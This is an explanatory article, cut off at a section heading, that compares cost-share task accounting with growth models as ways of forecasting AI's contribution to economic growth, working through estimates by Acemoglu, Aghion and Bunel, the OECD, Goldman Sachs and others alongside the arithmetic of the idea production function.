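# Cost-share estimates and growth models as ways of predicting how much AI will add to economic growth

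## Two ways to predict what AI will add to growth

Economists predict the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on economic growth in two main ways. One is to divide the economy's work into tasks, such as drafting a contract, estimate what AI saves on each, and add up the savings. The other is to model the whole economy over time, including how output pays for new machines and research, which in turn raise output.

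The predictions vary widely. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu added up the cost savings from AI and estimated about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists several other estimates near one point a year, including 1.5 points from the bank Goldman Sachs and 0.68 to 1.3 points from the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Some growth models produce growth above 10 percent a year. In 2024 Korinek and Suh got 18 percent for a world where machines take over all work within twenty years. By comparison, US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

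### What the figures measure

These numbers do not all refer to the same quantity. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Labour productivity is GDP per worker or per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more machines, buildings and software, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and capital produce more than before, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is output per unit of all inputs combined. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth.

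*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes a US economy without AI in which GDP grows by 2 percent a year. The labour force grows by 0.33 percent, so output per worker grows by 1.67 percent. Capital per worker also grows by 1.67 percent, and capital receives 40 percent of income, so capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67 points of the growth in output per worker. TFP growth contributes the remaining 1 point.

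A gain in TFP therefore leads to a larger gain in labour productivity once firms have invested to match it. Aghion and Bunel multiply the TFP gain by about 1.5 to estimate the labour productivity gain. The OECD published one forecast using both measures, with AI adding 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's 0.07 is a TFP figure, Goldman Sachs's 1.5 is labour productivity, and the 18 percent is total GDP growth, including ordinary growth. Converting the figures to the same measure closes little of the gap, since 0.07 points of TFP become only about 0.1 points of labour productivity.

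### Levels and growth rates

Confusing a one-time rise in the level of output with a lasting rise in its growth rate is a more serious mistake. If AI makes an economy 10 percent more productive over ten years, growth is about one percentage point a year higher during that time. Growth then returns to its old pace, and output stays 10 percent above the path it would have followed without AI.

An economy that permanently grows at 3 percent instead of 2 percent is also 10 percent ahead after ten years, and nobody could yet use the figures to tell the two cases apart. It is 22 percent ahead after twenty years and 63 percent ahead after fifty.

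Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combine both effects in one forecast, in a 2023 paper that Cunningham summarises. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that these workers' output is 60 percent of the economy, which raises the level of total output by 18 percent over ten years. They then add one percentage point a year to growth for faster innovation, with no end date. Output per worker nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in the official baseline. Anyone can check each part of the 18 percent calculation, but the extra point depends on how much research speeds up, which is much harder to know.

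Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise starting with the level of income and asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than double the historical pace. At 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

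Whether AI raises output once or raises growth for many years depends partly on what kind of technology it is. General-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity and computing, are used across most of the economy. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that these technologies add to productivity growth for many years because they spread widely, set off further inventions and keep improving. AI appears to have all these traits. But electricity, the combustion engine and the computer had them too, and Jones finds no lasting change in the American growth rate after any of them. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), this implies that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, and if AI is the next such invention, the baseline growth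 rate to which forecasters add AI's contribution already includes some of it.

### Cost shares and substitution

Both methods depend on what happens to the rest of the economy when one part gets much cheaper. A cost share is the fraction of total spending, or of GDP, that goes to an input, task or sector. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task or input can replace another. When one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. The two are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

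Imagine an economy with only two tasks, drafting and building, and 100 workers on equal pay. Twenty draft and eighty build, so drafting has a cost share of 20 percent. Then a free tool lets each drafter do ten times as much, and a draft costs a tenth of what it did. Workers can change tasks at will. The usual formula, which Korinek and colleagues also use, gives the price of the whole basket relative to its old price:

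P = (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

The same 100 workers now buy at price P, so output is multiplied by 1/P. With σ at 0.5, P is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.316)² = 0.745, and output is 34 percent higher. When σ is 1 the formula is undefined, and its limit is 0.1^0.2. The table gives the results for three values of σ. It also includes a small improvement, in which drafting gets 10 percent cheaper, and an extreme one, in which drafting costs nothing.

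| σ | Output if drafting is 10% cheaper | Output if drafting is ten times cheaper | Drafting's share of spending after the tenfold fall | Output if drafting is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | +2.1% | +34% | 7% | +56% |
| 1 | +2.1% | +58% | 20% | no limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | +2.2% | +180% | 71% | no limit |

When the tasks are complements, the economy soon has all the drafts it can use. Thirteen workers move from drafting to building, leaving seven drafting, and the shortage of builders limits growth. Economists call a task that output needs and that improves slowly, like building here, a bottleneck task or weak link. At σ = 1, nobody changes jobs, and drafting still accounts for a fifth of spending. When the tasks are substitutes, fifty-one builders move to drafting, which then makes up most of the economy.

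For a 10 percent fall in cost, the starting cost share alone predicts the gain almost exactly, so ignoring σ makes little difference in the column for the small improvement. For a tenfold fall, the same arithmetic gives a gain of 58 percent whatever σ is, which is far too high for complements and far too low for substitutes.

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if all the tasks software now performs became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and by less at a lower σ. Their formula holds the amount of all other work fixed. For the drafting economy it gives a gain of 25 percent instead of 56, because it leaves out what the twenty idle drafters would add by moving to building. The gain is finite in both calculations, but at σ = 1 it would be infinite.

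The predicted gains therefore depend heavily on σ, which economists know poorly. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, a value based on one estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates run from below 1 to above it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. So both papers, which share an author in Charles Jones, assume bottlenecks. The assumption is reasonable for an economy where most products need many kinds of work, but it greatly lowers the predicted gains.

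### The methods

Task accounting, which adds up savings by cost share, multiplies four numbers: the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work on which firms use it, the average cost saving there, and labour's share of income. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks by the start of 2030, firms use it on 40 percent of that work, and it cuts the cost by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Labour receives 60 percent of income. The product, 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, is 0.032, so total factor productivity (TFP) ends up about 3 percent higher. Hulten's theorem justifies the multiplication. It holds that a small productivity gain in one sector of an efficient economy raises TFP by the gain times the sector's sales as a fraction of GDP. The result is a rise in the level of TFP by a date about five to ten years away, and it leaves out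 the effects of new investment and faster research.

The estimate is only as accurate as its four inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs behind different estimates. Acemoglu gets 0.07 percentage points a year, while Aghion and Bunel get 0.68, about ten times as much, from the same formula because they use larger values for AI's reach, use and savings.

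Growth models start from assumed rules for how the economy works, rather than from estimated cost savings. The rules specify how output depends on labour, capital and technology, how much of its output a society invests, and how research effort yields new ideas. Economists then solve for the path of the whole economy over decades. They represent AI as a change to the rules, usually one that lets machines replace workers in more kinds of work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of such models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) focus on whether capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Capital is not yet that close a substitute, so an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, that limit would disappear and growth could keep accelerating, which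 economists call explosive growth.

The growth rate from such a model depends on its assumptions. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent by assuming full automation within twenty years. Growth can also be fast in some models without full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes one in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when machines do only 30 percent of tasks.

Task-based growth models fall between the two methods. In these models, output comes from many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. Jones and Tonetti simulate one in which growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but explodes around 2060 if all machines improve as fast as computers have. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, which is also task-based, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than without AI, depending only on how capable and how widely used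 AI becomes. In the most extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year, while the MIT Stone Center puts the corresponding gain in TFP at 13.4 percent over six years. Most of the difference between that gain and the 32 percent increase in GDP comes from the extra capital that automated work requires, which a TFP calculation leaves out by design.

The two methods therefore suit partly different questions. Task accounting estimates what a known set of AI uses will save by a near date, while growth models explore where the economy goes if machines can do nearly everything. Someone could consistently expect a small gain from AI over the next ten years and explosive growth after 2060. Moll and Imas come close to that position. They expect AI's abilities to keep exploding and grant that standard theory allows double-digit growth, but they think such growth is extremely unlikely within ten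 to fifteen years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. Each group's median forecast was 2.5 percent annual GDP growth, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Most of the disagreement among the experts came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

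The two methods disagree on three points. The first is whether a small cost share means small importance. Energy takes a modest share of spending, yet almost nothing runs without it. The second is how much the tasks AI doesn't automate limit growth. Sectors where productivity grows slowly tend to take a rising share of spending (the Baumol effect), and in some production one bad step ruins the product however good the others are (O-ring production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger). The third is how much AI adds to growth by speeding up research. In all three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. They call their figures a likely lower bound, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation that produces explosive growth in other models.

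## The case for cost shares: add up what AI saves, task by task

Task accounting rests on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If road hauliers find a way to carry 2 percent more freight with the same drivers, lorries and fuel, and their sales equal 5 percent of GDP, TFP rises by 2 percent times 5 percent, or 0.1 percent. Economists call a sector's sales divided by GDP, here 5 percent, its Domar weight. The calculation doesn't require knowing who the hauliers' customers are or what they do with cheaper freight.

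### Why the theorem holds

Firms buy haulage until one more load adds only as much to the value of their output as it costs, so the price of a load measures what one more load is worth. Two percent more loads are therefore worth 2 percent of the hauliers' sales, or 0.1 percent of GDP, as long as everyone else carries on as before.

In practice, other people will change what they do. As freight gets cheaper, some firms will ship more, and some drivers may take jobs in bakeries. When the improvement is small, these moves add almost nothing. In an efficient economy, a driver who had moved to a bakery before the improvement would have produced bread worth as much as the lost freight, because otherwise a bakery would already have offered better pay. A small improvement opens only a small gap between what a person's work is worth in the two jobs, so each move adds little. Both the gap and the number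 of people who move grow with the size of the improvement, so the gain from moving grows with its square. Economists therefore describe the effects of reallocation as second-order.

In the economy of twenty drafters and eighty builders, these effects are small when the cost saving is small. With σ = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the cost of drafting raises output by 2.04 percent if nobody changes jobs. If people move to where their work is worth most, just under one drafter becomes a builder and output rises by 2.08 percent. Reallocation matters much more after a tenfold fall in the cost of drafting, which raises output by 22 percent if everyone stays put and by 34 percent if thirteen drafters move.

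For an economy with many sectors, the result is a sum:

TFP growth = sum over all sectors of (sales ÷ GDP) × (productivity growth in the sector)

A sector's weight has to be based on its sales, not on the value it adds. A baker sells bread for 100 and pays 60 of it for flour. If the baker gets 1 percent more loaves from the same flour and the same work, the extra bread is worth 1. That is 1 percent of sales but 2.5 percent of the 40 that baking adds. Flour counts in the miller's sales and again in the baker's, so the weights of all sectors add up to more than one. In the usual model, tasks do not buy from one another, so each task's weight is its share of total cost, and the weights add up to one.

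The same result can be stated in terms of costs. If a group of tasks accounts for 5 percent of spending and AI makes them 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer inputs, and people can use the saved inputs to make something else.

The proof assumes that the improvement is small, because the weights describe spending before it happened. It also assumes competitive markets. If a firm with market power holds its price above its costs, buyers value an extra unit more than the work that goes into it, so moving workers into or out of that firm changes total output by itself. Production must also have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Otherwise a sector becomes more or less efficient as it grows or shrinks, and the effects of moving workers no longer cancel out. The theorem also takes labour and capital as given.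 If cheaper tasks lead firms to buy more machines, GDP rises by more than TFP does.

### The 0.66 percent estimate

The best-known application to AI is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He models an economy that makes one final good from many tasks, each done by either workers or capital, including software. By Hulten's theorem, he needs only the share of GDP that goes to tasks AI will affect within ten years and the average cost saving on those tasks. All his inputs come from studies from 2023 and 2024.

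Acemoglu takes the first number from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks in O*NET, a database that breaks American occupations into tasks. The ratings gave the share of each task's activities that AI could affect, in steps of a quarter, and allowed for software that developers might build on the language models of the time. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if more than half of its activities were affected. Weighting each occupation by its total pay, he found that 19.9 percent of American work was exposed, which he rounds to 20.

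Exposure means only that AI could do a task, and using AI may cost more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would save money in 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied this percentage to every kind of exposed task because he had no other source, and he warns that doing so "is not an innocuous" step. By this estimate, automation would save money in 0.23 × 0.20, or 4.6 percent, of all tasks.

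For the saving, he had three experiments. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on a version of GPT-3, finished a standard JavaScript job 55.8 percent faster. White-collar workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. Customer-service staff at a real company dealt with queries about 14 percent faster when they had an AI assistant. Acemoglu set the programming result aside, since Copilot had trained extensively on exactly that sort of job, and averaged the other two to get 27 percent. This is a saving on labour alone. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of exposed work, so the saving on total cost is 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is then:

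0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is 0.66 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, a gain of a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft had 0.71 percent because it used a labour share of 0.57. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on that draft, the writer warned that the 0.71 was for the whole decade and added that 0.71 points a year would have been plausible. With the programming experiment included, the saving on total cost is 19.3 percent and the ten-year gain is about 0.9 percent.

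The theorem is exact only for very small changes, but the error here is tiny. If costs fall 14.4 percent on 4.6 percent of spending, the full price formula gives a gain of 0.69 percent when σ is 0.5 and 0.77 percent when σ is 2. Bottlenecks and substitution therefore have almost no effect on the low figure, and critics who argue for a much larger one have to dispute the inputs.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success and few details that depend on the situation. Other exposed work is harder, such as judgements with no agreed right answer, where a model can only copy what people in the same job did. He assumes that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on hard ones. Multiplying the estimate by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.8, gives 0.53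 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative, and no experiment supports the figure of one quarter.

To estimate the effect on GDP, Acemoglu has to assume how much investment follows. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did after earlier waves of automation, it rises by 1.4 to 1.56 percent. He doesn't count the extra growth as a benefit, because people pay for the additional machines by consuming less.

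### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu counts AI that takes over a task and AI that helps a person do the task faster. He leaves out better AI for work that machines already do, such as software that guards a computer network. He reasons that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. The AI exposure ratings support this, since they correlate negatively with measures of exposure to robots.

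He also leaves out changes in quality. The writers with ChatGPT worked faster, and graders marked their text 18 percent higher. The quality of the customer-service staff's work fell slightly, though that could have been chance. Ignoring both results was reasonable with such thin evidence, but it probably makes his estimate too low for written work.

New tasks, which for Acemoglu include new ways of organising production, are a larger omission. He writes that they could raise productivity more than savings on existing tasks, but he doubts that all of them would be good for people, since some would be manipulative advertising, deepfakes or automated attacks on computers. To estimate the harm roughly, he uses a study of social media in which revenue of about $53 per user a month accompanied a welfare loss worth $19. At that ratio, AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people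 worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

Critics of Acemoglu's estimate object most to its omission of research. He sets research aside in a sentence because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the excluded channels the most important ones and argues that even a mild change, such as more use of computing in research, could double productivity growth. The objection is fair against the paper's broad title and against anyone who cites 0.66 percent as AI's total effect, but it is weaker against the figure as a ten-year estimate of savings, which is how he derives it.

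### Larger answers from the same formula

Economists who kept the formula and changed the inputs have found gains many times larger. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, multiply the same four terms:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. Their estimate of exposure is 3 times Acemoglu's, the share of exposed work where AI is profitable to use is 2.2 times as high, and the saving is 1.5 times as high. The labour share is the same as in his April 2024 draft. In logarithms, exposure explains about half of the difference between the two estimates, profitability a third and the saving a sixth.

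Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on profitability. They take the 23 percent to be the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate at current costs, and they expect that share to rise as costs fall. Computing power had been getting about 22 percent cheaper each year, and at that pace around half of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips do not reduce the cost of using AI one for one, because other inputs limit the savings. His point is a reason to expect less than 80 percent, but it hardly justifies assuming no progress.

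Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60 percent is weaker. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that occupations require, whereas two studies that rated tasks one by one put exposure at 18.5 and 19.9 percent. An occupation can depend mostly on abilities that AI shares and still include many hours of work that AI does not shorten. Aghion and Bunel then apply to all of this work a 40 percent saving that experimenters measured on single, well-chosen tasks. The threshold in the lower estimate errs the other way, since it counts no savings where AI could do a quarter or half of a task, so a figure between the two estimates is more defensible than either.

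Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, apply the formula industry by industry in *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024). They assume a gain of 30 percent on exposed tasks and consider several scenarios. In one, 23 percent of firms use AI after ten years, while in another 40 percent do and AI's abilities also expand. These scenarios produce the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

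Even the bottom of that range is almost four times the 0.66 percent estimate, though the adoption rate of 23 percent is the same. About half of the difference, in logarithms, comes from the labour share. The OECD economists do not multiply by it, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk, the computer and the office. The rest comes from wider exposure and from links between industries, as when cheaper legal work lowers the costs of banks and builders. If the bottom of the range belongs to the low-adoption scenario, together they amount to a reach of about 36 percent, since 0.025 ÷ (0.30 × 0.23) is 0.36. Leaving out the labour share is a modelling choice that is right where firms use the freed equipment for something else, but overstates the gain where the office stays the same size.

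The OECD economists then subtract a little for the Baumol effect. Later versions gave larger results. A December 2025 draft, whose abstract the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) reproduced in *奇跡か伝説か*, gives 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. The published version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and gives up to 0.9 points. Its subtraction for the Baumol effect is still small, as long as consumers switch easily between products or workers and capital can move between industries.

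The industry detail also explains why the estimates differ between countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, find that AI can speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, software, publishing and professional services, compared with 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. The five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the American economy but only about 15 percent of the Japanese, Italian and German ones. Projected gains in labour productivity are therefore larger in the United States and Britain (0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year) than in Italy and Japan (0.2 to 0.8). *AI meets trade* (2026), also from the OECD, adds international trade, extends the estimates to the G20 and again finds wide differences between countries.

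Goldman Sachs published its estimate of 1.5 points a year in March 2023, before any of these. As Cunningham summarises the method, the bank's economists judged that AI could do 13 of 39 kinds of work activity, up to a difficulty of 4 on a scale of 7. They concluded that AI could take over as much as a quarter of current work. They expected 7 percent of American workers to lose their jobs to it and 63 percent to work alongside it, and the level of productivity to rise by about 15 percent over roughly ten years. Those ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, and past technologies took around twenty years from the breakthrough to reach that point. The estimate is therefore for a later decade than the others, and treating it as a prediction for 2024 to 2034 makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

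Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's estimate of 18 percent has the fewest terms. It is the 30 percent gain multiplied by the 60 percent share of cognitive work. It makes no allowance for firms that do not adopt AI or for cognitive work that AI cannot help with, so it is better read as a ceiling for today's kind of AI than as a forecast.

At the other end, Cunningham lists a September 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It treats about 40 percent of GDP as exposed to AI, counting a job as exposed if AI could do at least half of its tasks, and keeps the 23 percent. It puts the saving on labour at 25 percent at first and 40 percent in later decades. It projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, with its yearly contribution to growth peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032.

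| Estimate | Work that AI can affect | Share of it on which firms use AI | Gain on each task | Result, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% off labour cost | 0.07, TFP |
| Penn Wharton | 40% | 23% | 25% off labour cost, later 40% | 0.15, productivity |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | varies by industry | 23% to 40% | 30%, not scaled by labour share | 0.25 to 0.6, TFP |
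| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, United States | varies by industry | 30% to about 60% | 30%, not scaled by labour share | 0.4 to 1.3, labour productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% off labour cost | 0.68, TFP |
| Goldman Sachs | up to 25% of work replaced | about half of firms at the start | no separate figure | 1.5, labour productivity |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 60% | all | 30% more output | 1.7, labour productivity, before any faster innovation |

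The estimates differ mainly in the share of tasks that AI reaches, which is exposure times use. From the first row to the last, that share rises thirteenfold, from 4.6 to 60 percent, while the gain on each task about doubles, from 14.4 to 30 percent of total cost. Most of the experiments measure the gain on each task, the input on which the estimates differ least. The estimates of AI's reach are partly guesses about what firms will decide in the 2030s.

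Some forecasts also share a source, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Cunningham's list includes a boost to productivity of 1.5 points a year from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, but the bank assumed that figure based on the Goldman Sachs and Baily papers. Several lower estimates for Europe share a framework. Economists at the IMF reused the 19.9, 23 and 27 percent figures and found a gain of about 1 percent over five years for Europe. The European Central Bank's estimate of about 0.3 points a year uses the same framework with GPT-4 ratings of 16,937 tasks.

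### Newer inputs, and a 20 percent estimate

The experiments behind the first estimates tested models that are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali 2025) gives a newer estimate of the gain on each task. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average, working either alone or with one of thirteen language models of different sizes and dates. Acceptable work earned $15 a task, and good work earned another $15. Base earnings per minute were 81.3 percent higher with AI, which is in effect a measure of speed because the base pay for each task was fixed. Graders also gave the AI-assisted work higher marks, 3.91 against 3.32 on a seven-point scale. Each additional year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

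From these results Merali estimates that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times the 0.66 percent. The calculation takes the 81.3 percent gain, adds five years of 8 percent improvements to represent the middle of the decade, and arrives at a gain of 175.1 percent. It then multiplies three terms:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The middle term should be a saving in cost, but 175.1 percent is a gain in output. A saving cannot exceed 100 percent, because the task would then cost less than nothing. A person who now does 2.75 tasks in the time that one used to take spends 36 percent of the old time on each, so the saving is 64 percent. Using 64 percent instead of 175.1 percent gives an answer of 7.2 percent over the decade.

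The calculation also leaves out profitability. Restoring the 23 percent lowers the answer to 1.7 percent. Merali drops the term because running a language model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's time, which is a good objection to a number that came from computer vision. But firms also hold back because they have to change how people work, check the output and accept the legal risk. The OECD economists expect 30 to 60 percent of US firms to use AI in their core business by 2034. Using that range in place of the 23 percent gives 2.2 to 4.3 percent.

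Even without that term, there is some case for a number above 7.2 percent. The formula values savings only on the amount of work that people did before, and they would buy more analysis if it were cheaper. If σ is 1, the full price formula gives 12 percent. Using the saving on labour from the middle of the decade also understates productivity at the end, when the saving would be 76 percent if the trend held. But getting to 20 percent requires assuming that people would buy 2.75 times as much of every exposed kind of work and still value each piece at the old price.

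The gain in the experiment also varied by type of task. AI raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on analytical tasks. On tasks that needed several steps with other software, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.18 a minute, which could have been due to chance. Applying the average gain to every exposed task in the economy therefore assumes that most work resembles the analytical tasks. However, participants had only a text chat with limited access to tools, so the experiment could not show how much AI agents save on multi-step tasks.

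Other estimates mix units in the same way, but this distorts their results less. Aghion and Bunel average gains in output with savings of time, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use a 30 percent gain in output, which is equivalent to a saving of 23 percent. For the 14 percent gain in customer service, the two measures differ by two percentage points. The difference is serious only for large gains, which are more common with newer models.

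The newer evidence raises the first estimate less than it seems to. An 81.3 percent gain in speed is a 45 percent saving, which is 1.7 times the 27 percent that Acemoglu used, not three times. Using 45 percent in the original formula raises the ten-year estimate from 0.66 percent to 1.1 percent. If adoption is 30 to 60 percent instead of 23 percent, the estimate rises to between 1.4 and 2.9 percent.

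That still uses the 20 percent exposure figure, which describes software built on language models from 2023. The OECD's 2025 estimates for the G7 use the same underlying ratings. The 30 percent in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario is an assumption, not a new measurement. Exposure is therefore the input that most needs replacing, and it also explains most of the disagreement.

### Checking the inputs one at a time

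The strongest reason to use the method is that people can observe and dispute each input separately. Raters can identify which tasks on a list AI speeds up. Statistical offices ask firms whether they use AI. Experimenters time workers with and without it, and national accounts give labour's share of income. Someone who thinks 23 percent is too low can change it and rerun the calculation in a minute, and readers can spot a mistake in units by checking the middle term.

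The answers are still imprecise, because the method multiplies its inputs together and their errors compound. When Aghion and Bunel used the lowest and then the highest published value for each input, the result ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, a factor of about 18. The inputs are also hard to measure. Experimenters tend to choose tasks that AI does well, which is why the OECD economists used only the three most precisely estimated results and not the largest. Official surveys ask about AI differently in different countries, and a firm that reports using AI may use it only for occasional emails, not for every exposed task.

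The formula is most useful for working back from a forecast to the inputs it requires. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points a year of labour productivity growth corresponds to about 1 point of TFP growth, or 10 percent over a decade. At the 14.4 percent saving from the first experiments, AI would have to be used for 69 percent of all work in the economy, including manual work, to reach that. At Merali's 45 percent saving on labour, the share would be 42 percent. If only 20 percent of work is exposed, even AI that did all the labour in those tasks for free would save just 10.7 percent of total cost. With that exposure, a forecast of more than about one point of TFP growth a year therefore needs a source of growth other than savings on existing tasks.

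## The case for growth models: output pays for research, and research raises output

Research is the most likely source of such growth because a single idea, such as calculus or the design of a vaccine, can make any number of people more productive at once. Other inputs have to be supplied to each worker, so a firm with a thousand workers needs a thousand computers. Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, concludes that income per person depends on the number of ideas, which in turn depends on the number of people looking for them. A growth model therefore needs an equation for how research produces ideas.

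### The idea production function

Economists call this equation the idea production function. Its usual form is:

new ideas per year = δ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP. S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how many more ideas are found when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. Below 1, they find less than twice as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

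The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help with new ones, as the microscope helped biology, and negative if researchers found the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work.

Dividing new ideas by A gives the growth rate of the stock:

growth of A = δ × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of S, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives the long-run result:

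growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ (1 − φ)

Take λ = 1 and φ = −2, so that 1 − φ is 3. If research effort rises by 4 percent a year, ideas and TFP grow in the long run by 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3 percent, a year. If research effort rises by 30 percent a year, they grow in the long run by 10 percent a year. Starting from 1.3 percent, TFP growth would reach about 4 percent after five years of the faster growth in research effort and about 7.5 percent after ten.

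A model with this property is semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the model, but it lasts only while research effort keeps rising. If a country with these values doubles its number of researchers once, on top of the usual 4 percent annual growth, TFP growth immediately doubles to 2.7 percent. It falls to 1.8 percent after 17 years and eventually returns to 1.3 percent. The stock of ideas ends up 26 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26.

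The ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ), here one third, is the return to research, r. When research effort rises permanently by 1 percent, the stock of ideas eventually rises by r percent.

### Why growth has followed population

Research effort can grow faster than population for a while if a rising share of people do research. Jones estimates that TFP growth accounts for 1.3 points of America's 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s. He attributes 0.7 points to a rising share of resources going into research, 0.3 to better use of talent, and 0.3 to a growing population. His example of wasted talent is Sandra Day O'Connor, who graduated third in her law school class in 1952 and whose only private-sector job offer was as a legal secretary. The research share and the use of talent can't improve forever, so only the 0.3 points from population growth can last.

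Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop that ran until the late nineteenth century, in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World output grew by about 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. From about 1880, however, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth in those countries has stayed roughly steady since.

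As evidence for the loop, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five cases are few, though, and the ancient figures are uncertain. Davidson also notes that most papers on very long-run growth put more weight on a one-time change around the industrial revolution. He assigns about a 75 percent probability to the explanation that rising population ultimately drove the steady growth since 1900. Because the United Nations expects population growth to slow, he forecasts that income per person would grow more slowly over a century without advanced AI.

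### When output can buy researchers

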